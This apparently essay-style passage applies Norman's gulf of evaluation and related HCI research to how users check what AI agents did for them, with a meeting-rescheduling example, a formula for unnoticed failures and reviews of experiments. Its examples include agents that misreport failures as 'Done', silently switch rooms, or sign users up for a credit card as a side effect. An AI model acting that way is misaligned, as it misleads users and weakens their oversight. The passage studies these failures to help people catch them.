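# The gulf of evaluation when AI agents act for their users

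## The gulf of evaluation, direct manipulation and delegation

The gulf of evaluation is the gap between a system's state and what its user can perceive, understand and compare with their goal. The term dates from the mid-1980s and comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It is also relevant to the newer practice of delegating tasks to AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out requests by taking actions in software, such as clicking, editing, buying or sending.

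Suppose a person tells such an agent, "Move the meeting and tell the participants." The agent moves the meeting from Thursday to Friday and answers "Done", but it doesn't notify anyone. The person reads the answer and turns to other work. On Thursday, two colleagues arrive for the meeting because they don't know it was moved.

This can happen without any unusual fault. In Google's *Events*, a reference page for programmers whose software edits Google Calendar, changing an event is separate from notifying its guests. The program sends the new time, and an optional setting determines whether all guests, only guests outside Google Calendar, or no guests receive a notification. Guests who use Google Calendar get the new time in their own calendars either way, as Google (2018) explained when it introduced the choice, so they can see the change if they look. Whether an agent makes this mistake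 depends on its tools. Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, which describes the calendar functions that Google offers to AI agents, lists "notify everyone" as the default. It is now ordinary for agents to edit calendars, and in October 2026 Google began requiring developers to mark the programs that call this service as AI-powered agents.

### Seven stages and two gulfs

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman started from a mismatch between people and machines. As Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, put it, a person's goals are psychological, while a machine's state consists of physical variables, and somebody has to translate in both directions. "Everyone comes on Friday" is a goal. A date field in a database is a state. Norman approximated the work of translation with seven stages, which look like this for someone who moves the meeting by hand:

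1. Establishing the goal: everyone should meet on Friday.
2. Forming the intention: change the calendar entry and let people know.
3. Specifying the action sequence: find the entry, drag it to Friday, send a notice.
4. Executing the action: the hand moves the mouse.
5. Perceiving the system state: the entry appears in another column.
6. Interpreting the state: that column is Friday, and the row is ten o'clock.
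7. Evaluating the state against the goal and the intention: Friday at ten is what the person wanted.

The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions a system lets the user take to get it. Users cross it in stages two to four. In stages five to seven they cross the gulf of evaluation, which runs from the machine back to the goal. Norman offered the theory as an approximation. Earlier versions had four stages, and he did not believe that clean, separable stages exist. In real activity, people skip some stages, repeat others and take them out of order.

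With the agent in between, each of the three stages of evaluation changes.

Evaluation starts with perceiving the outcome. The user who delegated the task sees a word on the screen, but not the calendar or the outgoing mail. Norman illustrates this difficulty with a bathtub that has separate spouts for hot and cold water, which make it hard to tell whether the mixture is right. A mixing spout solves the problem by letting the bather perceive the mixture directly.

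Then the user has to interpret the reply. The request had two parts, and "Done" could cover both or only the calendar change. Most people would take it to cover both.

Last, the user compares the outcome with what they intended. The comparison is easy but gives the wrong answer, because the user's picture of the state was already wrong. Norman pointed out two further difficulties at this stage that also apply to delegation. The first is that people hold intentions at several levels at once, and an outcome can satisfy one and miss another. The new date satisfies the intention to change the entry, but leaves unsettled whether everyone will come on Friday. The second difficulty is delay. Norman had a refrigerator with two controls that affected each other, and its temperature took 24 hours to settle, by which time he no longer remembered what he had adjusted. Someone who gives an agent a list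 of errands in the morning and reads the results after lunch is in much the same position.

### Direct manipulation

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman approached the matter from the other end, by looking at programs whose users loved them. They included full-screen text editors, the early spreadsheet VisiCalc and arcade games. In 1983 Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation*, gave the style they shared its name and four principles:

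- The object of interest stays visible all the time.
- The user performs physical actions or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
- Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect on the object shows at once.
- Beginners can do useful work with a few commands and learn the rest in layers.

The first and third principles narrow the gulf of evaluation. Shneiderman's favourite illustration was driving. The driver turns the wheel, sees the scene through the windshield shift, and corrects the turn while making it. Otherwise, the driver would have to issue one command to turn left by 30 degrees and another to find out where the car is pointing. Much office software of the time worked the second way. A person using a line editor, for example, had to ask for a printout to see whether a change had gone through.

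Shneiderman's remarks on video games are the most relevant to an agent that reports "Done". Every game he had seen kept a running score, and studies with schoolchildren found the continuous display extremely valuable. Messages such as "Very good" worked less well, since the same score means different things to different players. Players preferred to judge their own performance and could find these messages annoying or even deceptive.

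The principles have a weakness because neither Shneiderman's article nor the other key texts define "object of interest", as *Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter on later developments, points out. This matters for the meeting because the person cares about what the participants know as well as the calendar entry, and a calendar grid shows only the entry.

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) attributes the feeling of directness in direct manipulation programs to two separate causes, distance and engagement.

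Distance is the mental work of translating a thought into the machine's terms and back, and it has two parts. Semantic distance lies between what the user has in mind and what the interface's expressions mean. On the output side, for example, an operator may want to control how fast the water level in a tank rises when the gauge shows only the current level. The operator then has to watch the gauge over time and work out the rate, which a display of the rate would make unnecessary. Articulatory distance lies between an expression's meaning and its physical form. A moving graph and a table of numbers can carry the same information, but the graph is easier to follow.

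Engagement is the feeling of acting on the objects themselves. Hutchins and colleagues contrasted two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, the user and system exchange statements about a world that isn't shown, and the system describes the results of the user's actions. In a model world, the objects are on the screen, and the user acts on them and sees them change.

Hutchins and colleagues tied the gulfs to cognitive effort, and an agent's "Done" takes hardly any effort to read. It is in the user's own terms, so the distance seems short. But the user has lost engagement, and with it the chance to see the entry and the notices directly. The gulf can therefore feel narrow while the user's belief about the outcome is false, which is one reason conversation may widen it.

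To do the same task by hand, the user opens the week and drags the entry to Friday, where it then appears, as CustomGuide's *How to Edit a Google Calendar Event* shows. Google Calendar then offers a choice about notifying the guests, and a dialog box that Google (2018) added lets the user write them a message. If the day is wrong, the user drags the entry back. The grid does not show whether anyone has read the notice, but a user who clicked "Don't send" knows that none was sent. Acting by hand therefore gives the user some evidence about what happened that is lost when the task is delegated.

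The same texts also make a case for delegation. Hutchins and colleagues conceded that repetitive tasks are better done through a description than by hand, that direct manipulation handles whole classes of objects poorly, and that its precision depends on the user's hand. For example, dragging one meeting to a new time is easy, but moving every March meeting that includes a certain client is easier to request in words. Norman saw a risk in delegating such work, because intelligent tools that give no indication of what they are doing can turn the user into a bystander.

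### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict and explain what it does. Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which came three years before the chapter on the gulfs, reports his observations of people solving arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. Although they were experienced users, they pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid of wiping the calculator's memory. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people can "run" them only to a limited extent, and that people mix up the rules of similar devices. People also take extra physical steps to reduce the thinking they have to do, and pressing "clear" several times is sensible for someone who cannot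 see what is in the registers.

In the 1986 chapter, Norman distinguished three things. The Design Model is the designer's idea of the system, and the User's Model is the user's idea of it. The System Image is everything the system shows of itself, including controls, displays, manuals and error messages. Users form their model from the System Image alone, so the designer can influence their understanding only through what the system shows.

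Much of an agent's System Image is prose. A user who has moved meetings by hand remembers always being asked whether to notify guests, and may assume that the agent is asked too. That would be an example of Norman's confusion of similar devices. Or the user may expect the agent to behave like a human assistant, who has usually told everyone before saying "done". Johnson and Roberts wrote in *Direct manipulation*, a short piece on the Xerox Star office computer, that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant, agent or coworker.

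### Reports, traces and records

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task and some choice over how to do it. The agent acts through tools. Google's *MCP Reference* describes these as functions that a server makes available to a language model to perform actions in the real world. Afterwards, the user can learn what happened from three kinds of material.

A work report is the agent's own account, in words, of what it did and what resulted, and it can be as short as "Done". A trace is the step-by-step display of the agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots. A system record is evidence produced by software other than the model, such as a database entry, a file comparison or the contents of a shopping cart.

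In the meeting example, Google's calendar software returns the event after a successful change, and the new date in it confirms that the meeting was moved. Checking the notification is harder. The notification setting is part of the instruction that the agent sent, so the user would have to find that instruction in the trace or ask a colleague whether a message came. A screenshot in the trace shows the software's state at one moment, but the explanation beside it is the model's own text and can be wrong in the same way as "Done".

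### Judging a design

An interface can show the user more or less of this information. Five outcomes matter in judging whether it helps, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. In this example, an agent completes 100 tasks, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. The user checks every result and rejects 12 of the incorrect ones and 8 of the correct ones.

The detection rate is the share of wrong results that the user recognises as wrong, here 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. Accepting the other 8 is overreliance. The false alarm rate is the share of correct results that the user rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Both rates are needed to judge how well the user evaluates results, because a user who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the agent. Checking time also matters, because there is little point in delegating if checking takes longer than moving the meeting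 by hand.

A user's confidence should be compared with their accuracy. This user judged 84 of the 100 results correctly, rejecting 12 errors and accepting 72 successes. If the user felt 95 per cent sure on average, their confidence was 11 percentage points too high, and an overconfident user is likely to stop checking too soon.

Finally, the user has to correct the errors successfully. If the user repairs 9 of the 12 errors found, 11 of the original 20 remain, even though the detection rate was 60 per cent. Noticing that nobody heard about the meeting does not help if the user cannot work out how to send the notice, or works it out only on Thursday afternoon.

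Whether people like the interface is not on the list. The person who typed one sentence and read "Done" would say they were pleased if asked on the spot, because they have not yet noticed the mistake, so the error would not lower the design's score in a satisfaction survey. Hutchins and colleagues also warned that long practice can make even a poor interface feel direct, so that the system gets credit for work the user has done. And a display that seems like a good idea may not improve performance. Shneiderman, who began from users' enthusiasm, also described studies in which programmers with a detailed flowchart did no better at understanding, debugging or changing a program than programmers who had only the code. Those studies are only indirect evidence here, because they did not ask what people enjoyed.

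Norman would have objected to leaving pleasure out altogether, since creating pleasant, even fun, systems was one of the two main aims of the 1986 chapter. Pleasure may well determine whether people keep using a design, but it doesn't indicate whether the participants know about Friday.

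## Theory of how conversation widens the gulf

Much of the theory about delegating work to software comes from studies of aircraft automation in the 1980s and arguments about "software agents" in the 1990s. Most of this work implies that delegating through conversation makes all three stages of evaluation harder, but research on how people talk to each other suggests that dialogue can also make them easier.

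### The objects leave the screen

*Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, a 1998 article, also contrasts a model world with a conversation, calling them an "environment" and an "agent". When an agent is the intermediary, the user may have nothing to perceive except its reply.

Aviation has the best-documented cases of people losing track of a process they are responsible for. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The plane would normally have swung to the right, which the crew would have felt, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

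Aviation researchers call this kind of event an automation surprise. The crew loses track of what the automation is doing, and it then does something they did not expect. A common cause is a mode error, in which a person takes an action that would be right if the system were in a different state. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied both problems among airline pilots and linked them to automation that could do a great deal by itself but showed little of what it was doing.

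Norman blamed such accidents on missing feedback, not automation itself. One of his cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the silence did not seem odd. Norman also proposed a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to keep correcting the plane would probably say so and wonder aloud why.

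Office agents can also work around a problem without telling the user. Suppose the usual room is taken on Friday, so the agent books one in another building and replies "Done". Switching rooms lets the agent finish the task, but it also leaves the user with no sign that anything unusual happened.

A record of the correction may not help, because people can fail to notice evidence that is available to them. Autopilots turn the same control wheels that pilots use, so the 747's crew could in principle have seen the problem early. On another flight, with a fuel leak, neither pilot noticed that the wheel had turned until the second officer remarked on a puzzling fuel gauge. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of that incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report. Similarly, an agent's trace may contain the notification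 setting without the user noticing it.

Norman wanted something like the running conversation of a good crew, rather than more alarms, which crews already found too numerous and unreliable. He admitted that nobody knew how to build this. Programmers could write a monitor for a known fault, but not for faults they had not anticipated. With language models, an agent can now comment on almost anything that happens during a task, but it still has to pick out what matters and describe it correctly.

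The aviation cases show how silence can hide a failure, but not how often it does, because Norman chose cases that had gone wrong. They are also only loosely comparable to office work, because pilots are supposed to watch their instruments, while people delegate errands so that they don't have to keep watching.

Some effects of an agent's work are in places the user would not think to look. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier research and their own experience building agents to identify twelve problems in communication between people and agents. One is how a user learns about side effects. In their example, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. The user could check the flight, find it correct, and still not know about the card. Someone who booked by hand would know about it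 because they had filled in the application.

Reporting everything doesn't solve the problem either. Bansal and colleagues also imagined an agent that manages a user's social media accounts and sends updates about every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of messages and overlooks the one about a post that now coincides with a sensitive industry event.

### A description in place of the result

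Once the result is off the screen, the user has to interpret a description of it, and even silence can serve as one. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) gives the example of Don, who wants to put two files in a folder called "public" for his supervisor. He types a command to copy the first file to "public", and the computer shows only a prompt, which means it is ready for the next command. He copies the second file and gets another prompt, but later finds neither file where he expected it. He had forgotten to create the folder, so the computer wrote the first file under the name "public" and then overwrote it with the second.

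Don made a mode error, because the same command means one thing when the folder exists and another when it doesn't. Both commands were legal, so the computer reported no error, and Don took that to mean they had worked. Brennan's remedy was to have the computer name the file it had written to, which would have shown Don how it had interpreted his command. A reply of "Done" is friendlier than a bare prompt, but it gives the user no more information about how the command was interpreted.

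A longer reply can mislead in other ways. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1997, first printed in 1994) observed that when a system recognises spoken words, people assume that it understands language fully. Similarly, when an agent describes a task fluently in its work report, people may infer that it did the task well.

Even when the result is visible, the user may not know how the agent produced it. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a well-known public dataset about leaves. It used simulated data because its code-running tool had no internet access, although ChatGPT could browse the web in other circumstances. They also imagined an agent that proves the same theorem twice but checks only one of the proofs with a theorem prover. A user who reads only the two proofs cannot tell that one has much stronger support.

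Omissions are even harder to find. If an agent writes a 100-page literature survey that mentions nothing by a certain researcher, the user can't tell, however carefully they read it, whether the researcher published nothing relevant or the agent failed to search the right places.

### A goal without a fixed standard

In the last stage, the user compares the result with the goal, which requires a sufficiently definite goal. Researchers in automated planning write goals in formal languages, as lists of conditions that must hold at the end, so anyone can check the conditions one by one. Bansal and colleagues noted that ordinary language is easier to use and can express more, but is ambiguous and often incomplete.

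Users can delegate a task with precise instructions. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, described a marketplace called Kasbah in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the edited text of a debate. A student could tell a Kasbah agent to sell a second-hand CD, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until near the end of a two-month period. Afterwards the student could judge the agent's negotiating by checking the price and date of the sale against those instructions.

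Bansal and colleagues asked two chatbots for recent papers citing a particular earlier paper. Microsoft's Copilot returned links to the earlier paper itself. ChatGPT returned two papers, although a few hundred had cited the earlier one. The researchers suggested that a user could refine the goal by setting a minimum number of papers or saying whether self-citations count. But the researchers knew roughly how many papers to expect, and a user who didn't might have accepted two as the complete answer.

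In 2024 Hari Subramonyam and colleagues introduced the term "gulf of envisioning" for the difficulty of turning a goal into a workable request. Before typing anything, the user has to work out whether a language model can do the task, how to ask for it, and how to recognise a good result. Norman's theory largely takes this work for granted, because it begins with a person who has a goal and can form an intention. The gulf of envisioning also affects evaluation, because a user who never decided what would count as success may judge the result against the agent's own summary of the task in its work report.

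A typed request lets the user leave a choice open without noticing it. When someone drags a calendar entry instead, the calendar program's prompt about notifying the guests forces them to choose. Conversation does not create the vague goal, since the person dragging the entry may not have thought about the guests either.

### The Shneiderman and Maes debate

Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in 1997, at conferences on interface design, and much of their argument was about who is responsible for the result. Shneiderman wanted users to understand the display and predict what the system would do, so that they could take responsibility for what they did with it. He objected to the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they suggest that the computer is responsible. He also thought that making software seem human deceives users and makes its behaviour harder to predict.

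Shneiderman's best evidence was a chart of about 4,700 young offenders that plotted each person's age against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases took longer. The chart also showed some strange lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. Clicking on the points revealed a group of people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Nobody had asked about drug raids, and Shneiderman doubted that a programmer could make an agent anticipate everything a person might spot in such a picture. A display can also reveal an error that the user never thought to ask about, while a report usually covers what its writer considered relevant.

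Maes argued that people would have to delegate anyway. Computers now connected people to a vast, disorganised and constantly changing network, users were less trained than before, and the number of tasks kept growing, so sliders and buttons were no longer enough. People also did not want to do some tasks themselves, however good the interface was. Maes said she would not repair her own car engine even with a perfect interface, and that she was content to give up control over the details if the mechanic did a reasonable job.

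Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must understand what an agent does and its limits and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman said he could have written her closing slide. He accepted adaptive software beneath a predictable interface, much as an engine adjusts itself while the driver presses the pedal.

Each side used an argument that has since weakened. Shneiderman pointed out that several commercial programs controlled by natural language had disappeared, while direct manipulation had survived. Conversational software is now in everyday use. Maes expected that agents would rarely be right every time, so she worked on applications where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page. That argument does not cover agents that spend money, delete files or send messages, and the understanding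 and control she asked for matter more for them.

An accident at one of the debates illustrates Shneiderman's worry. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent, and a colleague was using it to photograph the event. The camera focused on the poster behind the speakers, and Shneiderman found out only when he looked through the slides, almost all of which were useless. He put part of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, part on the photographer, and perhaps part on the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

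Norman wrote in the essay on agents that such feedback would have to let users find out which actions an agent has taken, trace the sequence and undo any step they reject. He also wanted agents to take expensive actions only with explicit permission, and added that nobody yet knew how to provide all this. Boy, replying to the debate some years later, argued that direct manipulation suits simple systems but becomes complex itself when the system is complex. He wrote that designers usually intend agents to simplify work, but that agents tend to change its nature and people still need training. For users of AI agents, the new work includes checking what the agent did.

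### How dialogue can narrow the gulf

The case for conversation starts from how people avoid misunderstanding each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding as the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She doesn't catch the end and asks, "have a car?" He says "Yeah", and she answers "No". She needs this short repair to understand the question.

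Clark and Brennan argued that people in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a sensible next remark, rather than assuming so until someone complains. They also argued that people want stronger evidence when details matter. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time.

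Brennan applied this to computers and argued that direct manipulation and conversation are not opposites, because both work when they give people timely evidence of what has happened. Sketchpad, a drawing program from 1963, was an early model for direct manipulation, yet its creator, Ivan Sutherland, described using it as conversing through line drawings. Brennan concluded that how well an interface supports grounding matters more than whether it resembles a tool or an assistant. Language interfaces at the time did this badly, but she thought designers could fix that. Language can handle whole sets of things at once, and it can also refer to absent things and to actions at other times or places.

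Susan Brennan and Eric Hulteen proposed that a spoken interface should let the user know how far it has got with a request. Their eight states run from not listening, through hearing and interpreting the request, to carrying it out and reporting the outcome. If the system fails, it should make clear at which state. It should also ask for confirmation before a risky action, so that someone who says "Read email messages" and hears "Do you want to delete email messages?" can still prevent the deletion. When recognition has been going well, the system can skip most of these checks.

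Dialogue of this kind could help at every stage of evaluation. The user can ask, "Did the guests get a message about Friday?", which a calendar grid doesn't allow, and the agent can look up the instruction it sent and answer in one sentence. It can also explain what "Done" covers and help settle the goal in advance. When a user asks for papers by Peter Clark, a name that many authors share, the agent can ask which one the user means or, as Bansal and colleagues suggested, choose the one in the user's field.

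But grounding concerns understanding, and two people can understand each other about something false. If the user asks whether everyone was notified and the agent wrongly answers "Yes, everyone", the conversation has gone smoothly but the gulf is as wide as before. The final state in Brennan's scheme suggests a remedy, because the system reports relevant evidence from the application itself. An answer that shows the setting from the calendar instruction lets the user check the claim, while a second assurance from the same model may not add much.

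Brennan also pointed out that people cannot repair a misunderstanding they don't recognise, and a user who has just read "Done" has little reason to inquire. Under Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimise the total work that both sides put into understanding each other, and they choose whichever techniques take the least effort in the medium they are using. An assistant in a shared office can point at the calendar, but in a text chat showing things takes more effort and accepting a short reply takes almost none, which makes the problem worse. The chat does leave a transcript that the user can review later, which speech does not.

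According to the theory of grounding, conversation could narrow the gulf. Whether it does depends on users asking questions and on the agent giving true answers, with evidence that users can inspect.

### A model of unnoticed failures

A simple formula shows how these factors combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

U = f × r × (1 − d)

Here U is the share of tasks that end in a failure nobody notices, f is the failure rate, r is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, and d is the share of failures the user catches when checking. The formula assumes that the user checks every reported success and always notices when the agent admits a failure.

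Suppose that f is 0.10, r is 0.8 and d is 0.5. Out of 100 tasks, 10 fail. The agent reports 2 of these as failures and the other 8 as successes. The user catches 4 of the 8, which leaves 4 unnoticed.

Because the factors multiply, halving the number of failures reduces U as much as halving the share that the agent misreports. Either change would leave 2 unnoticed failures instead of 4, and so would raising the detection rate from 50 to 75 per cent. An agent that fails more often can leave fewer unnoticed failures if it reports them honestly. For example, an agent that fails at 20 per cent of its tasks but misreports only a tenth of those failures leaves 1 unnoticed in 100 tasks.

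Few users check every reported success. If a user checks a random share c of them, the last factor becomes (1 − c × d). In the example, a user who checks one in four would miss 7 of the 10 failures, and a user who never checks would miss 8.

### When checking pays

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often "Done" is wrong. If the agent also reports every real success, the 100 tasks produce 98 reports of "Done", of which 90 are true and 8 are false. Any one report therefore has an 8 in 98 chance of being wrong, or about 8.2 per cent.

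Suppose that an undetected failure loses the user 60 minutes and that catching it saves all of that time. A check catches half of the false reports, so it saves an average of 8/98 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or about 2.4 minutes. A check that takes longer than this loses time on average. If checking also makes the user reject a tenth of the correct results and spend 5 minutes redoing each, the average saving falls to about 2 minutes.

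The limit also falls as agents improve. The table keeps the other assumptions, without the false alarms, and changes only the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Wrong reports of "Done" | Most that a check is worth | Unnoticed failures per 1,000 tasks, checking all | Unnoticed failures per 1,000 tasks, checking none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 in 98 | 2.4 minutes | 40 | 80 |
| 1% | 8 in 998 | 14 seconds | 4 | 8 |
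| 0.1% | 8 in 9,998 | 1.4 seconds | 0.4 | 0.8 |

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, opening the calendar to check may take more time than it saves on average, so a user who considers only time could reasonably stop checking. But each missed failure still loses the user an hour, and the user now misses all the false reports instead of half. If the failure rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent and the user stops checking as a result, unnoticed failures fall from 40 to 8 per 1,000 tasks, which is a fivefold drop compared with a tenfold drop in failures overall.

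If a failure would waste 10 hours instead of one, a check is again worth about 2.4 minutes, even at the 1 per cent failure rate. A user can reasonably skip the check for a routine lunch and do it for a meeting that people are flying in to attend.

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but the rate may fall as failures become rare. In an essay on self-driving cars, Norman repeated an earlier warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent after hundreds or thousands of hours without trouble. If the detection rate dropped from 50 to 20 per cent, a check at the 1 per cent failure rate would be worth about 6 seconds instead of 14. In his essay on agents, Norman also predicted that users would find complete reports annoying once they trusted an agent, but would still want access to them, just as people look over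 bank statements that rarely contain errors.

The values have to be measured. Finding r requires comparing agents' reports with system records, and finding d and the time a check takes requires watching people check. Measurement is also needed to show whether a change to the interface affects only one factor. A detailed trace might raise the detection rate but make each check too long to be worth doing, and a confident report might make the user check less often.

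The model also leaves out harm to other people, such as the two colleagues who turn up on Thursday, and assumes that every failure can still be fixed once someone catches it. It treats each task as separate, although the same fault can recur. An agent whose settings never notify guests will fail the same way every time it moves a meeting. One check that uncovers the fault could prevent all the later failures, so the first few checks of a new kind of task may be worth far more than 2.4 minutes each.

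## Experiments on mental models and visible controls

The number of errors a user catches depends partly on what they know about the system and how much of its work they can see. Experimenters have tried to improve both by teaching people how a system works and by keeping its work on screen where people can change it. Most of these experiments measured speed, understanding or satisfaction, and only a few counted the errors people caught.

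### Learning how a device works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to use a control panel's switches and buttons to make one of its lights flash. Half first learned that the panel supposedly fired the "phaser bank" of the starship Enterprise, and that power flowed inside it through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers. The other half learned only which controls to operate. Both groups then practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

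The people who knew the model learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the others. Over three later tests they used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Some of the procedures were deliberately inefficient, and a week later the people who knew the model took a shortcut in 48 per cent of the cases that allowed one, compared with 16 per cent for the others. But the lesson about the model took 19 minutes and saved only about 13 minutes of training, so the benefit was in accuracy and later speed.

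One malfunction tested whether people could interpret what the panel showed, and both groups did badly. The phasers did not fire, although a light showed that the main accumulator was working. The fault therefore had to be in the phasers, so trying the other accumulator was pointless. About 80 per cent of the people who had learned the model tried it anyway. The model group also decided that the device was broken without pressing the firing button about 50 times, compared with about 15 for the other group, even though the model group made fewer errors overall.

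In a second experiment, people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those with the model reasoned from it and finished in almost the minimum time, while the others relied on trial and error. Kieras concluded in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that a model helps when people can infer the exact steps from it, and that the general principles behind a device are not important. If this holds for agents, a lesson on neural networks would do little to help someone who delegates calendar work. Knowing that the agent can move an entry without sending a notice would be more useful, because the user would then know what to check.

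### Explaining a recommender

Unlike a control panel, a system that learns from its user does not do the same thing every time. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct its choices, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock. Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used it for five days. All of them had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and thirty had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar.

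The extra lesson improved people's understanding, and the difference remained on the fifth day. Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days of using the service. Yet the people without the lesson grew more confident in their understanding, rating it 5.25 out of 7, up from 4.5 and almost level with the other group's 5.3. Someone who has used an agent for a week may likewise feel that they understand it better when they don't.

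It is less clear that understanding led to better results. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists. People whose understanding improved most were more likely to feel that adjusting the system had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Since there is no correct playlist, the experiment could not measure how well people caught errors.

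The next year, the same group's *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined what an explanation should contain. In the study, 17 people listened to recommended songs and read explanations of why the system had chosen them. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). Three of the four best scores for understanding came from people whose explanations were high in both. Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst scores. Simplified explanations that covered the whole system led to better scores, but people trusted them least. One participant did not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness.

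"I moved the meeting to Friday" is a sound but incomplete report if it leaves out the notices. The study makes it plausible that such reports leave people with a poor understanding, but each group had only four or five people, and the researchers measured how well people understood the recommender in general, not whether they noticed a particular wrong result. Even with a complete list of the information the system used, all 17 participants at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

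### Learning where an AI errs

A user can know when not to rely on a system without knowing much about how it works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied users' knowledge of when not to rely on an AI. Participants in their experiments received recommendations from an AI and decided whether to accept or override each one. To do this well, they had to learn the AI's "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

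The researchers examined two properties of the boundary and one of the task. Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe. Stochasticity is whether the AI fails only some of the time in the cases where it is prone to fail. Dimensionality is how many features the task has. An agent that never notifies guests from outside the company has a simple, consistent boundary that a user could learn after one or two failures. If the agent sometimes misses outside guests, and only for repeating meetings, the user may never see the pattern. In the experiments, all three properties affected people's mental models and how well the person and the AI performed together. People found it easier to learn when to trust the AI if its boundary was simple and it failed consistently.

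In related user studies, updates that made an AI more accurate could make the person and AI perform worse as a team, because the new version failed in cases where the old one had been correct and people had learned to trust it. This is a particular problem for users of commercial agents, whose models change often.

It may help to tell users about the boundary instead of leaving them to discover it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Developers would need to know where the AI fails, and an agent's failures may depend on the wording of a request or the layout of a website. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people.

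### Visible objects against commands and chat

The early evidence for direct manipulation came from comparisons with typed commands. In *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation*, Margono and Shneiderman had beginners manage files, after a short training period, on an Apple Macintosh and on an IBM PC with typed commands. The beginners worked faster on the Macintosh, made fewer errors and were more satisfied. These errors were the users' own, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice an error the computer made on their behalf, which is what matters in delegation.

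*DirectGPT* (2023) extended the comparison to language models. Twelve people edited text, code and simple drawings in a copy of ChatGPT and in a version with direct manipulation. Both versions used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second version kept the document or drawing in one place on the screen. Users could select a word or shape and type a short request that applied only to it, drag objects into a request, reuse earlier requests as buttons, and undo changes.

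Tasks took 56 seconds on average with direct manipulation and almost two minutes with chat. With direct manipulation, people needed 1.9 requests per task instead of 3.7, and the requests were less than a third as long. They reached the three-minute limit in 8 per cent of tasks, compared with 35 per cent with chat. They also rated their results as closer to the target, except when editing code, where the ratings hardly differed. Code already has names and an order that people can refer to, so pointing adds less.

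The experiment did not measure whether people caught errors. Participants judged for themselves how close they had come to the target, which was always on display. But their comments suggest why the design might help. With chat, the model returned the whole text after each change, and one participant called it "basically impossible" to verify that nothing else had changed. When a user of the other version selected a word, the software had the model rewrite only that word and then inserted the result in its place, so the rest of the text could not change and the user had much less to check. Limiting what a model can change may be more reliable than showing the user every change afterward.

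Visible feedback can also mislead. While the model worked, the objects the user had selected or mentioned pulsed on the screen. If the user asked the model to turn every circle blue except one, the pulsing circle was the one that would stay the same.

### Keeping intermediate work open to inspection

Three experiments in data analysis and programming tested tools that let people inspect the steps behind a result, and all three recorded how often people accepted faulty work.

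*WaitGPT* (2024) draws a diagram of an analysis while a language model writes the code for it. Each operation, such as filtering or merging, appears as a box, and the user can open the resulting table, change the operation's settings or ask about it. Twelve postgraduate students judged the model's work on ten tasks, five with the diagram and five with only the code and its comments. The work on six of the tasks contained an error. In one, the user wanted the ten best-paid current employees, but the model included people who were on leave.

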